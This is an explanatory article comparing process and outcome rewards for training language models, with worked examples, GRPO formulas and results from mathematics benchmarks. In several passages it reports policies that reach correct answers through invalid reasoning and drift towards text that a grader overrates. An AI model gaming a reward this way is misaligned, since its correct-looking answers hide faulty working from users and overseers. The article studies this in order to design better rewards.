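# Process rewards and outcome rewards in training language models: why the better choice depends on the task

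## What process rewards and outcome rewards are

Outcome rewards and process rewards are two ways of scoring a language model's work during reinforcement learning. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward depends on the quality of the steps that lead to it. A teacher who marks only the last line of a pupil's working gives an outcome reward, and one who marks every line gives a process reward.

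A language model first learns from a very large body of writing to assign a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers then train it further in a stage called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists three post-training methods: fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify. Most comparisons of process and outcome rewards concern tasks with verifiable results.

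In each cycle of reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way at large scale. Each update used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the main part of the reward came from a program that tested the final result. Although DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on example solutions, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates.

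### Terms and formulas

The *policy* is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, either from the start or from an intermediate point. The *trace* is the full sequence of reasoning steps or actions that the policy produces for one problem.

A *step* is one unit of a trace that a grader can mark separately, such as a line of working, a tactic in a formal proof or a call to a search tool. Where a step ends is partly a matter of convention. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind paper that framed the comparison between process and outcome rewards, treats each line of a solution as a step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) first trained their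 model to put each step on its own line so that a program could find the boundaries. The *horizon* (*H*) is the number of steps between the start of a task and its final result.

Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, define the two rewards by how much arrives at each point of the trace. Their formulas count tokens; the versions here count steps. Let *x* be the problem and *y* the trace, with steps *y*₁ to *y*_H. An outcome reward has a single term, at the end:

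$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(x, y) & \text{if } t = H \\ 0 & \text{if } t < H \end{cases}$$

In the simplest case *R* is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. A process reward has a term for every step, and the total for the trace is their sum:

$$r_t = p(x, y_1, \dots, y_t), \qquad \text{total} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} p(x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

Here *p* is the grader's score for step *t*, given the problem and everything written so far.

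A step cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the basic training rule credits each step with the sum of rewards from that step onward, called the return. Every step in a trace has the same return, *R*, under an outcome reward, but the return can differ from step to step under a process reward.

### One problem, three traces

Take an invented problem. Ana has 4 bags with 6 marbles in each. She gives 9 marbles to her brother and shares the rest equally among 5 friends. How many marbles does each friend get? The answer is 3. Suppose the policy writes these three traces:

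- a sound trace: 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 9 = 15; 15 ÷ 5 = 3;
- a lucky trace: 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 9 = 16; 16 ÷ 5 = 3;
- a late-slip trace: 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 9 = 15; 15 ÷ 5 = 2.

The lucky trace contains two errors that cancel. The subtraction is wrong, and the division then drops a remainder. The late-slip trace is correct until its last line. A careful grader who gives each valid step 1 and each invalid step 0 produces these scores:

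| Trace | Final answer | Outcome reward | Step rewards | Sum of step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Lucky | 3 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Late slip | 2 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |

The sound trace gets the highest score under both rewards, though the lucky trace ties with it under the outcome reward. The lucky trace scores higher than the late-slip trace under the outcome reward and lower under the process reward.

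The scores differ for two reasons. First, the final answer in the lucky trace gives no sign of an error, so under the outcome reward the false line "24 − 9 = 16" has a return of 1. Second, the outcome reward doesn't show where an error is. It correctly signals a mistake in the late-slip trace, but all three lines have a return of 0, including the two good ones. The step rewards give those lines returns of 2, 1 and 0, which puts the fault in the last line. Lightman and colleagues noted that on a wrong solution both kinds of label show that a mistake exists, but only step labels show where it is.

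The outcome reward works better over many attempts than a single trace suggests. A policy that calculates 24 − 9 as 16 will usually reach a wrong final answer, so the outcome reward still makes that mistake less likely. Uesato and colleagues expect process and outcome feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than in other fields for much the same reason.

The marble problem resembles those in GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder benchmark of 12,500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty, each with a final answer that a program can check by exact match. Much of the evidence on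 process and outcome rewards comes from these two benchmarks.

Lucky traces also occur in practice. Uesato and colleagues give an example from a model trained only on final-answer correctness. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. The model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but justified the last line by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day". A person would mark that step wrong, while a program that compares only the numbers would pass the whole trace.

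### What is judged, when the score arrives, and who judges

The mask example shows why the word "process" does not fully specify how a reward works. The designer of a reward separately chooses what the grader judges (the answer or the steps), when the training algorithm receives the score (once at the end or after each step), and who or what does the judging. Papers that use the same word often differ on one of these choices.

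The timing of rewards causes the most confusion, because a process reward can be given after each step or once at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem) with either one score at the end of the output or one at the end of each step. But a grader can also judge every step and return a single score. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) did this in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, where they trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Their process reward is the fraction of steps that are correct, with a penalty for traces much longer than the reference solution. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) combines a score for matching a reference trace with a score for the final answer, and by default gives the trace score a weight of 0.8.

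Such a reward keeps much of the benefit of detecting bad steps but doesn't show where they are. If the careful grader from the marble example reported only the fraction of valid steps, the lucky trace would get 1/3 and the late-slip trace 2/3. The lucky trace would no longer pass as perfect, but the algorithm wouldn't receive any information about which lines were bad.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) formally defines the two terms differently. Process supervision reveals the reward for each step, and outcome supervision reveals only the sum of those rewards at the end of the trace. Under this definition, the late-slip trace would get an "outcome" score of 2, although its answer is wrong. Apart from the division by the number of steps and the length penalty, this sum is what Palandye and colleagues call a process reward. A theorem about outcome supervision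 in this sense is about when feedback arrives, and it does not directly cover a grader that checks only the answer.

Timing is also a matter of degree. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a scheme in which labels arrive every *k* steps. Nearly every step has a label when *k* = 1, and only the outcome has one once *k* reaches the horizon.

As for who judges, there are four common options:

- A program. An *answer checker* is a fixed program that tests the end result. For *DeepSeek-R1* it compared mathematical answers with known ones and ran computer code against test cases. Programs can check steps too. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives a check for each operation from the types of input and output that the operation declares, so nobody has to label steps.
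- A person. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators only for the first major mistake, and counted every step from there on as incorrect.
- A trained model. An *outcome-supervised reward model* (ORM) learns from labels on whole solutions to predict whether a solution is correct. A *process-supervised reward model* (PRM) learns from step labels to score each step. Both produce predictions, which can be wrong.
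- Repeated rollouts. As *MM-PRM* (2025) explains, a developer can sample many continuations from one point in a trace and score the step by the share that reach the correct answer. After "24 − 9 = 16" few continuations would end in 3, so the step would score low.

Rollouts make the first decision less clear because they score a step using only evidence from final answers. ORMs do too. The ORM that Uesato and colleagues trained gives a score after every step, but it estimates the chance that the trace will eventually reach the right answer, while their PRM estimates the chance that the steps so far are correct. Whether a grader is process-supervised therefore depends on the labels it learned from, and scoring every step is not enough.

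The choice of judge can change how the marble traces rank. Suppose a program compares the result of each line with the reference results 24, 15 and 3. It marks the last line of the lucky trace correct because the result is 3, even though 16 ÷ 5 is not 3. The lucky trace then gets two steps out of three, the same as the late-slip trace.

### Ranking finished answers and training the model

A grader can also be used to rank solutions, without any reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each test problem, scored them with a separate model they called a verifier, and returned the solution with the highest score. The verifier was an ORM because its training labels recorded only whether each solution reached the correct final answer. This ranking improves the answers a user receives without changing the model that writes them.

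Lightman and colleagues also studied ranking only. They compared ORMs and PRMs by how often each picked a correct solution from many candidates, and deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result, often cited in favour of process rewards, is direct evidence that step labels can produce a better grader for MATH problems, but only indirect evidence about what happens when a policy trains against that grader. Uesato and colleagues tested both ranking and reinforcement learning, and Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, treat the two as separate applications.

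A score that is good enough for ranking solutions can be too coarse for training. To rank solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. With a perfect grader, the sound trace would get 1 and both flawed traces 0. That works for ranking because only the top candidate counts. In training, the scores of the losing attempts also matter because they change the policy, and multiplying would give a trace with one late mistake the same 0 as a trace with nothing right in it.

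Training also changes the text that the grader scores. A ranking system draws its candidates from a fixed model, whereas a policy under training shifts towards whatever scores well, including text that the grader overrates. Ranking can also select overrated text. Cobbe and colleagues found that performance began to fall once their smaller verifier had more than about 400 candidates to choose from, and they suspected that the larger pool contained wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

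Neither reward is inherently better. An answer checker is easy to run and, on a problem with a known numerical answer, hard to dispute, but it also rewards solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Step scores can catch that faulty reasoning and locate a late mistake in an otherwise correct solution, provided that a person or model can judge the steps reliably. On many tasks, judging steps takes a lot of work or gives uncertain results. Uesato and colleagues concluded that the choice will often depend on context.

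## How step scores are made and how each reward changes the model

Step scores can come from people, language-model judges, repeated rollouts, models trained only on outcomes, reference solutions or formal checkers. These sources differ in cost and in the errors they make. Some scores estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate whether it makes a correct final answer more likely. The training algorithm then uses the scores to update the policy, and the way it does this has side effects. For example, one common method penalises correct steps that come before a mistake.

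### Where step scores come from

PRM800K is the set of human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected for solutions to MATH problems. Labellers saw the problem, its correct final answer and the solution to be labelled, split into lines. They did not see a reference solution, because the researchers wanted to avoid biasing them towards one route. The instructions told them to label a step neutral if it was reasonable, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise.

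In the first phase, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point. Many of the alternatives were repetitive, and the phase produced only about 5% of the labels. In the second phase, labellers judged whole solutions that the model had written in advance, stopping at the first negative step. In each of ten rounds, the researchers sent labellers the solutions with wrong final answers that their best PRM so far had scored highest. They retrained the PRM between rounds. A wrong solution with a high score contains at least one step that the PRM has misjudged, so labels on it are especially informative. In a smaller experiment, where a large PRM supplied the labels instead of people, this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling.

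Human labels are expensive, and some are wrong. Before the second phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers kept inserting test questions afterwards and removed people whose quality fell too far. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, infer from the 75% threshold that up to a quarter of the labels may contain errors. But the threshold was only the minimum score for passing the entry test, and nobody measured that error rate in the data.

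A PRM trained on such labels also makes mistakes of its own, usually on steps that read well. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The PRM accepted a step claiming that, because there are five colours, there are five ways to exchange balls of the same colour. There are ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice moved when he makes his choice.

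A language model can take the labeller's place. *FaithMed* (2026) describes the training of models that search for medical evidence before they answer, with a judge model that checks each step against written rubrics. The rubrics depend on the step. For a search, the judge looks at how the model acquires evidence, and after a search has returned something, at how the model appraises and applies it. Such a judge works in fields without numerical answers, but it can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a grader that also estimates its own reliability. If μ is the estimated chance that a step is correct and κ is a learned measure of confidence, the adjusted score is

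$$s = \mu - 0.5\,\sigma, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

A step with μ = 0.8 scores 0.78 when confidence is high (κ = 99) and 0.70 when it is low (κ = 3).

Rollouts score a step by the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, so they need only an answer checker. Math-Shepherd is the dataset most closely associated with this method. According to Pisano and Navigli, it reduces each share to a label of good or bad. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) applies the method to agents, using a fixed model to write the continuations. Rollouts replace human labour with computing. Eight continuations from each line of a ten-line solution mean generating 80 more texts, and the estimates are still rough. If the true chance of success is one half, the standard error with eight continuations is about 0.18, and halving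 it takes four times as many. *The Critical Horizon* adds that continuations of the same beginning share its flaws, so their results are correlated, which limits how much they show about a kind of step across many problems. At a correlation of 0.2, 500 continuations are worth about five independent ones.

Errors in rollout scores typically come from the model that writes the continuations. A wrong step scores well if the model often corrects it later, and a correct step scores close to zero if the problem is too hard for the model to finish.

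Implicit rewards require neither step labels nor continuations from each step. A developer trains a language model only on whether complete solutions are right, and then compares the probability it gives each token with the probability from a reference model. The score of a step is the sum of the differences in log-probability over its tokens:

$$\text{score}(\text{step}) = \beta \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{step}} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

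Here π_φ is the outcome-trained model, π_ref is the reference model and β is a scaling constant. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites a proof that one type of preference training can learn any token-level reward in this form, given suitable training data. Pisano and Navigli list PRIME among the methods that derive step signals this way. The scores take few resources to produce, but the model has to learn from patterns across many solutions which step of a failed solution was at fault.

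Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, also extracts step scores from outcome data. An ordinary reward model learns only from its score at the last token, and its earlier scores are mostly noise. Given only the first half of each of two responses, the baseline models picked the better response 48% to 60% of the time. Nikulkov added a training penalty for gaps between each token's score and the final score, and another for jumps between the scores of neighbouring tokens. The largest model's accuracy on half-finished responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%. In one example, a response lists the Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 where 8 belongs. The score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as later numbers are correct.

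Outcome-only training has so far produced much weaker error-finders than step labels. Nikulkov compared several on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in worked mathematics solutions:

| Grader | Training labels | GSM8K problems | Omni-MATH problems (harder) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | steps | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Nikulkov's model, 8B | outcomes | 68.9 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
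| Best implicit-reward model, 8B | outcomes | 72.1 | 26.7 | 43.2 |

The scores are F1 scores, which are low if a grader misses errors or flags correct work. The step-labelled model has nine times as many parameters as the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. Still, the gap is far wider on the harder problems.

If a problem has a worked solution, a program can compare each step of an attempt with it. This requires one reference solution per problem and almost no extra work per attempt. The program can pass a wrong step that happens to reach the expected number, as in the lucky marble trace. It can also reject correct work that takes another route, such as writing "4 × 6 − 9 = 15" on one line without stating the expected intermediate result, 24.

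Formal checkers avoid these errors on tasks with exact rules. Pisano and Navigli used puzzles such as block stacking, the Tower of Hanoi and Sokoban, written in a formal language that defines every action and its effects. At each point along a solution their program draws random actions, and a planner that always finds an optimal plan sorts them into five classes:

| Class of action | Score |
|---|---|
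| Impossible in the current state | 0 |
| Possible, but the goal is then out of reach | 0.25 |
| Possible, but the best plan must then return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Possible, but part of no optimal plan | 0.75 |
| Part of an optimal plan | 1 |

The program produced 984,974 scored steps from 14,714 problems, without the graphics processors that large-scale rollouts require. The classification is exact, though people chose the spacing of the scores. The method only works where someone can write down all the rules. The puzzles are also short, with optimal plans averaging about eight actions, because Pisano and Navigli left out problems with extremely long plans.

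### Correct steps and useful steps

The planner's scale rates both legality and progress. Only moves in the lowest of its five classes break a rule. The other four classes measure progress, because a legal move can still lose the game, as when a Sokoban player pushes a box into the wrong corner.

Correctness depends on the step and on what came before it. Progress also depends on who continues the work. Let μ be the policy that writes the continuations. Its *value* V is the chance of success from a given point. The *Q-function* gives the chance of success after a particular step from that point, and the *advantage function* is the difference between them:

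$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

Here *s* is the problem and everything written so far, and *a* is the next step. Some invented figures show how the three kinds of score come apart:

| Step | Correct? | Chance before (V) | Chance after (Q) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble problem: "Ana has 4 bags" | yes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Marble problem: "4 × 6 = 24" | yes | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
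| Marble problem: "4 × 6 = 26" | no | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Hard competition problem: the key substitution | yes | 0.02 | 0.10 | +0.08 |

The correctness score is the same for the first, second and fourth steps. The Q-function scores an empty restatement of an easy problem far higher than the key idea in a hard one, and it scores even a plain error higher than that idea. Only the advantage separates how much a step contributed from how easy the problem was.

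Rollout scores and the scores from Nikulkov's model are both estimates of Q. Nikulkov notes that the model's scores capture the expected outcome, not the intrinsic quality of the text so far. Human labels are mainly about correctness, although the distinction between "neutral" and "positive" in PRM800K is about progress. That distinction made little difference when Lightman and colleagues ranked solutions. Their PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when they counted neutral steps as good and for 77.4% when they counted them as bad, a difference of four problems. A correct step that makes no progress does not make the final answer wrong, so the way neutral steps are counted has little effect on a ranking judged by final answers, but it matters more in training.

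### Why advantages are safe to add up and Q-values are not

Jia and colleagues prove that if each step's reward is its advantage under any policy μ, good or bad, the policy with the highest total reward is also the best policy for the original task. They also prove that if each step's reward is its Q-value under μ instead, the policy with the highest total reward can be a worse one for that task.

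The proof rests on an identity known as the performance difference lemma. If *J*(π) is the average reward that policy π earns on the original task, then

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where the average runs over traces τ that π writes. Since *J*(μ) does not depend on π, whatever maximises the right-hand side also maximises *J*(π).

For a written solution with an outcome reward *R*, the lemma holds because the intermediate values cancel. Let V_t be the chance that μ would succeed if it continued from the first *t* steps. The advantage of step *t* is V_t − V_{t−1}, and that of the last step is *R* − V_{H−1}. When the advantages are summed, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, which leaves *R* − V₀. The new policy cannot change V₀, the chance of success before the first step, so it can raise its total only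 by raising *R*. The Q-values, by contrast, add up to V₁ + V₂ + … + V_{H−1} + *R*. A policy can increase that total by reaching points from which μ would probably succeed, even if its own result is worse.

Jia and colleagues give an example with two decisions. The first leads to place *b* or place *c*. The second earns 1 or 0 at *b* and 2/3 or 1/2 at *c*, so the best route is through *b*. But if μ takes the poorer option at both places, its value is 0 at *b* and 1/2 at *c*, which makes going to *c* first look better.

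| Route, with the better second decision | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through *b* | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through *c* | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Training on Q-values leads to *c* and loses a third of the available reward. Here the advantages equal the true rewards because μ earns 0.

The example proves that Q-values can mislead, but not how often they do so in the training of language models. The positive half of the result identifies the best policy, but training may not find it quickly. If μ never solves the problem, V is 0 everywhere, every step before the last scores 0, and the step reward reduces to an outcome reward. When advantages are estimated, the guarantee loosens as the estimation error and the horizon grow. Correctness scores have no such guarantee, because rewarding each valid step can favour a policy that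 writes more valid steps than the problem needs.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

GRPO, the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, also uses the word "advantage", but for something simpler: a number that it calculates from the scores of a group of attempts. An older algorithm, PPO, compares each result with a baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average score as the baseline. DeepSeek sampled 64 attempts at each question. With a single update per batch, each token's contribution to the change in the policy is

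$$\hat{A}_{i,t}\; \nabla \log \pi(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

where *o*_{i,t} is token *t* of attempt *i* at question *q*. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely. A separate penalty, the KL term, pulls the policy back towards a reference model.

Under an outcome reward, every token in an attempt has the same advantage. It is the attempt's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

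$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The process version first normalises all the step scores in the group together. If *r*_{i,j} is the score of step *j* in attempt *i*, and **R** is the collection of all these scores,

$$\tilde{r}_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(\mathbf{R})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{R})}, \qquad \hat{A}_{i,t} = \sum_{j:\ \text{end}(j) \ge t} \tilde{r}_{i,j}$$

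A token's advantage is thus the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones.

Take a group of two attempts at the marble problem. The sound trace scores 1, 1, 1. The other attempt writes 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 9 = 16; 16 ÷ 5 = 4, which scores 1, 0, 0 and ends in a wrong answer. The outcome rewards are 1 and 0, with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. The six step scores have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so a correct step normalises to +0.71 and a wrong one to −1.41. (Both calculations use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of scores.)

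| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound trace, outcome advantage | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sound trace, process advantage | +2.12 | +1.41 | +0.71 |
| Wrong trace, outcome advantage | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong trace, process advantage | −2.12 | −2.83 | −1.41 |

The process version puts the heaviest penalty on the line with the first error in the wrong trace. It also penalises the correct line before it, because that line's advantage includes the two bad scores that follow. The three lines of the sound trace are equally correct, but it reinforces the first line three times as strongly as the last because more good steps come after it.

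The outcome version learns nothing when all attempts have the same reward. Each reward then equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and only the KL term still acts on the policy. This happens when all attempts fail and also when all succeed. Suppose that the wrong trace appears in a group with the late-slip trace, which scores 1, 1, 0 and also ends in a wrong answer. The step scores still differ:

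| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both traces, outcome advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late-slip trace, process advantage | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong trace, process advantage | −1 | −2 | −1 |

A group with the sound trace and the lucky trace is the opposite case. Both answers are right, so the outcome advantages are 0, while the process advantages are the same as in the first table.

The warning about Q-values applies to this method. DeepSeek built the training data for its reward models with a method like Math-Shepherd's, so the step scores resemble Q-values, and the algorithm adds them up. Subtracting the group mean does not fix this, because the mean is the same for every step, and the amount that must be subtracted to turn a Q-value into a true advantage changes from step to step.

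*FaithMed* groups steps that follow similar observations and retrieved evidence, and normalises scores only within each group. A search then gets credit for scoring higher than other searches in a similar situation, which brings the baseline closer to the value at that point.

Even a step can be too coarse a unit when it contains hundreds of tokens. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate how much a PRM's score would change if an empty padding token replaced each token in turn. A gradient approximation gives all these estimates in one forward and one backward pass. If *R*_s is the step's score and *w*_i is the token's share of the total influence within the step, the token's reward is

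$$R_i = R_s + 0.5\, w_i R_s$$

Every token keeps the full step score, and the most influential tokens receive an extra reward or penalty. Wu and colleagues then add the result to GRPO's outcome advantage.

### Step credit hidden in outcome rewards

In practice, the outcome version of GRPO assigns some credit to individual steps, even though it appears to treat every token in an attempt alike. In the marble example, both attempts begin with "4 × 6 = 24". The sound trace pushes the probability of that line up with an advantage of +1, and the wrong trace pushes it down with −1. These pushes cancel because they act on the same text in the same context, so the policy changes only from the point where the attempts diverge.

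Sullivan and Koller prove the general case. Suppose that *m* attempts in a group share a beginning. The tokens in it are identical, so each attempt contributes the same gradient multiplied by its own advantage. The total is

$$m \times \frac{\text{mean reward of the } m \text{ attempts} - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

This update is the same as if a grader had scored the shared beginning by the average success of its continuations. That scoring is the rollout method, applied to attempts the algorithm has already sampled. The proof assumes that the algorithm averages over all tokens in the group, as common software does, rather than first averaging within each attempt, as in the original formula. It also assumes only one update per batch, so GRPO's limits on large changes never take effect.

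How much credit this provides depends on how much text the attempts share. Sullivan and Koller measured this overlap while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With six attempts per group, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared beginnings, and with 36 attempts, all 1,100 groups had some. However, these counts include groups where two attempts share only an opening phrase. The share of each attempt that overlapped with others grew sharply as accuracy levelled off. Two attempts that make the same argument in different words share nothing. Once an attempt's wording differs from all the others, its remaining tokens receive the plain outcome advantage.

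The factor *m* can also strengthen a penalty on the beginning of a good attempt. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, three of six attempts share a beginning and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The attempts with the shared beginning average 0.33, below the group mean of 0.42, so that beginning has a negative advantage (−0.22, using the sample standard deviation). The algorithm applies this penalty three times, which makes the beginning of the best attempt less likely.

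Sullivan and Koller propose dividing each token's contribution by the number of attempts that share it. They tested this on a toy task with 16 possible paths. In one setting, the best path shared its first move with paths that earned −1, and all other paths earned 0.7. By the end of training, standard GRPO never chose the best path, and the modified version chose it 75% of the time. On mathematics benchmarks, the modified version did better in 15 of 20 comparisons, though many of the differences were within the margin of error.

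### Combining step scores into one number

Ranking solutions requires a single score for each one, and so does a process reward that arrives only at the end. The formula for combining step scores can change which solution wins. In this invented example a PRM has estimated the chance that each step is correct:

| Step scores | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
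| Three steps: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.70 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Three steps: 0.99, 0.3, 0.99 | 2.28 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Six steps, each 0.9 | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Summing the step scores favours long solutions. Averaging them removes that bias but gives a single error little weight in a long solution. A solution with nineteen steps at 0.99 and one at 0.3 averages 0.96, more than a solution with three steps at 0.9. The product estimates the chance that every step is correct, if errors are independent, and it falls with every additional step. The minimum depends only on the weakest step. The maximum would suit only a task in which one good step is enough, because no mistake can lower it. In this example, it ranks the solution with the probable error first.

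*VersaPRM* (2025) lists the minimum, the average and the last step's score as options. The last step's score suits a grader that estimates the chance of eventual success, because that score takes the whole solution into account. If the grader judges each step separately, the last score would not reflect the error in the second row.

The choice between the product and the minimum has mattered little for ranking. Lightman and colleagues' PRM solved 78.2% of the test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems. They note that the product slightly biases the ranking against longer solutions.

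The difference between the sum and the product is much larger in long tasks. *The Critical Horizon* considers a task of 100 steps in which each step is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The expected number of correct steps is 99, which looks almost perfect. The chance that all 100 are correct is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Suppose a policy gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time. If a single error spoils the result, the policy fails almost two times in three. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9% increases the chance of a flawless solution from 37% to 90%, but a reward based on the sum of the step scores barely increases, because the expected number of correct steps rises only from 99 to 99.9.

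The product of the step scores measures the right thing but is hard to learn from. If each of *H* steps is correct with probability *p*, the sum averages *Hp* and the product averages *p*^H. The product's gradient is smaller than the sum's by a factor of *p*^{H−1}. With 100 steps at 95% accuracy, that factor is about 0.006, so the learning signal is very weak while the policy still has much to learn.

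*The Critical Horizon* therefore proposes to start with the sum and shift weight to the product as the policy improves:

$$J_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\, J_{\text{sum}} + \lambda\, J_{\text{product}}$$

with λ rising from near 0 towards 1. The proposal assumes that one invalid step ruins the whole solution. That holds for a formal proof but not for a solver who tries a value, sees that it fails and tries another. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples the model solves a problem about remainders in just this way, testing 3 before it finds that 5 works. A product or a minimum treats such a solution fairly only if the grader accepts an abandoned attempt as a valid step.

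## Experiments on mathematics that compare the two rewards

Researchers have compared process and outcome rewards on mathematics problems since 2022. The two usually produce similar numbers of correct answers. The gaps were wider in experiments where the graders also differed in other ways, such as how much information they had about each problem. The quality of the reasoning differs more. Models trained only on final answers tend to reach a larger share of their correct answers through faulty steps, though one experiment from 2026 suggests the opposite.

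*Final-answer error* is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. *Trace error* is the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contains at least one wrong step. In the marble example, the late-slip trace counts toward final-answer error and the lucky trace counts toward trace error.

### Similar answers, different working

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. In the outcome version, the model started with five worked examples in its prompt, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and learned from those that reached the right answer. In the process version, it learned to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. The often-quoted "process" result therefore comes from supervised fine-tuning, without a process reward. Later experiments in the study added reward models.

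At test time, each model again generated 96 solutions per problem. The researchers chose one either by majority vote, which takes a solution with the most common answer, or by using a reward model.

| Training | Solution chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
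| Reinforcement learning on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning against an ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the final-answer errors of the two basic methods differ by about 16 problems out of 1,319, which could be chance. The difference in trace error is much larger. The trace-error figures are noisy, because they rest on 200 correctly answered problems per model and the raters often disagreed about which steps were wrong. But training on answers has a higher trace error than imitation whether both raters must agree that a step is wrong (7.9% against 4.8%) or one rater is enough (31.7%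 against 18.0%).

The outcome method needed far less labelling, because a final answer is only one to four tokens per problem, while a full solution is hundreds. Uesato and colleagues concluded that training on final answers is efficient when only the answer matters.

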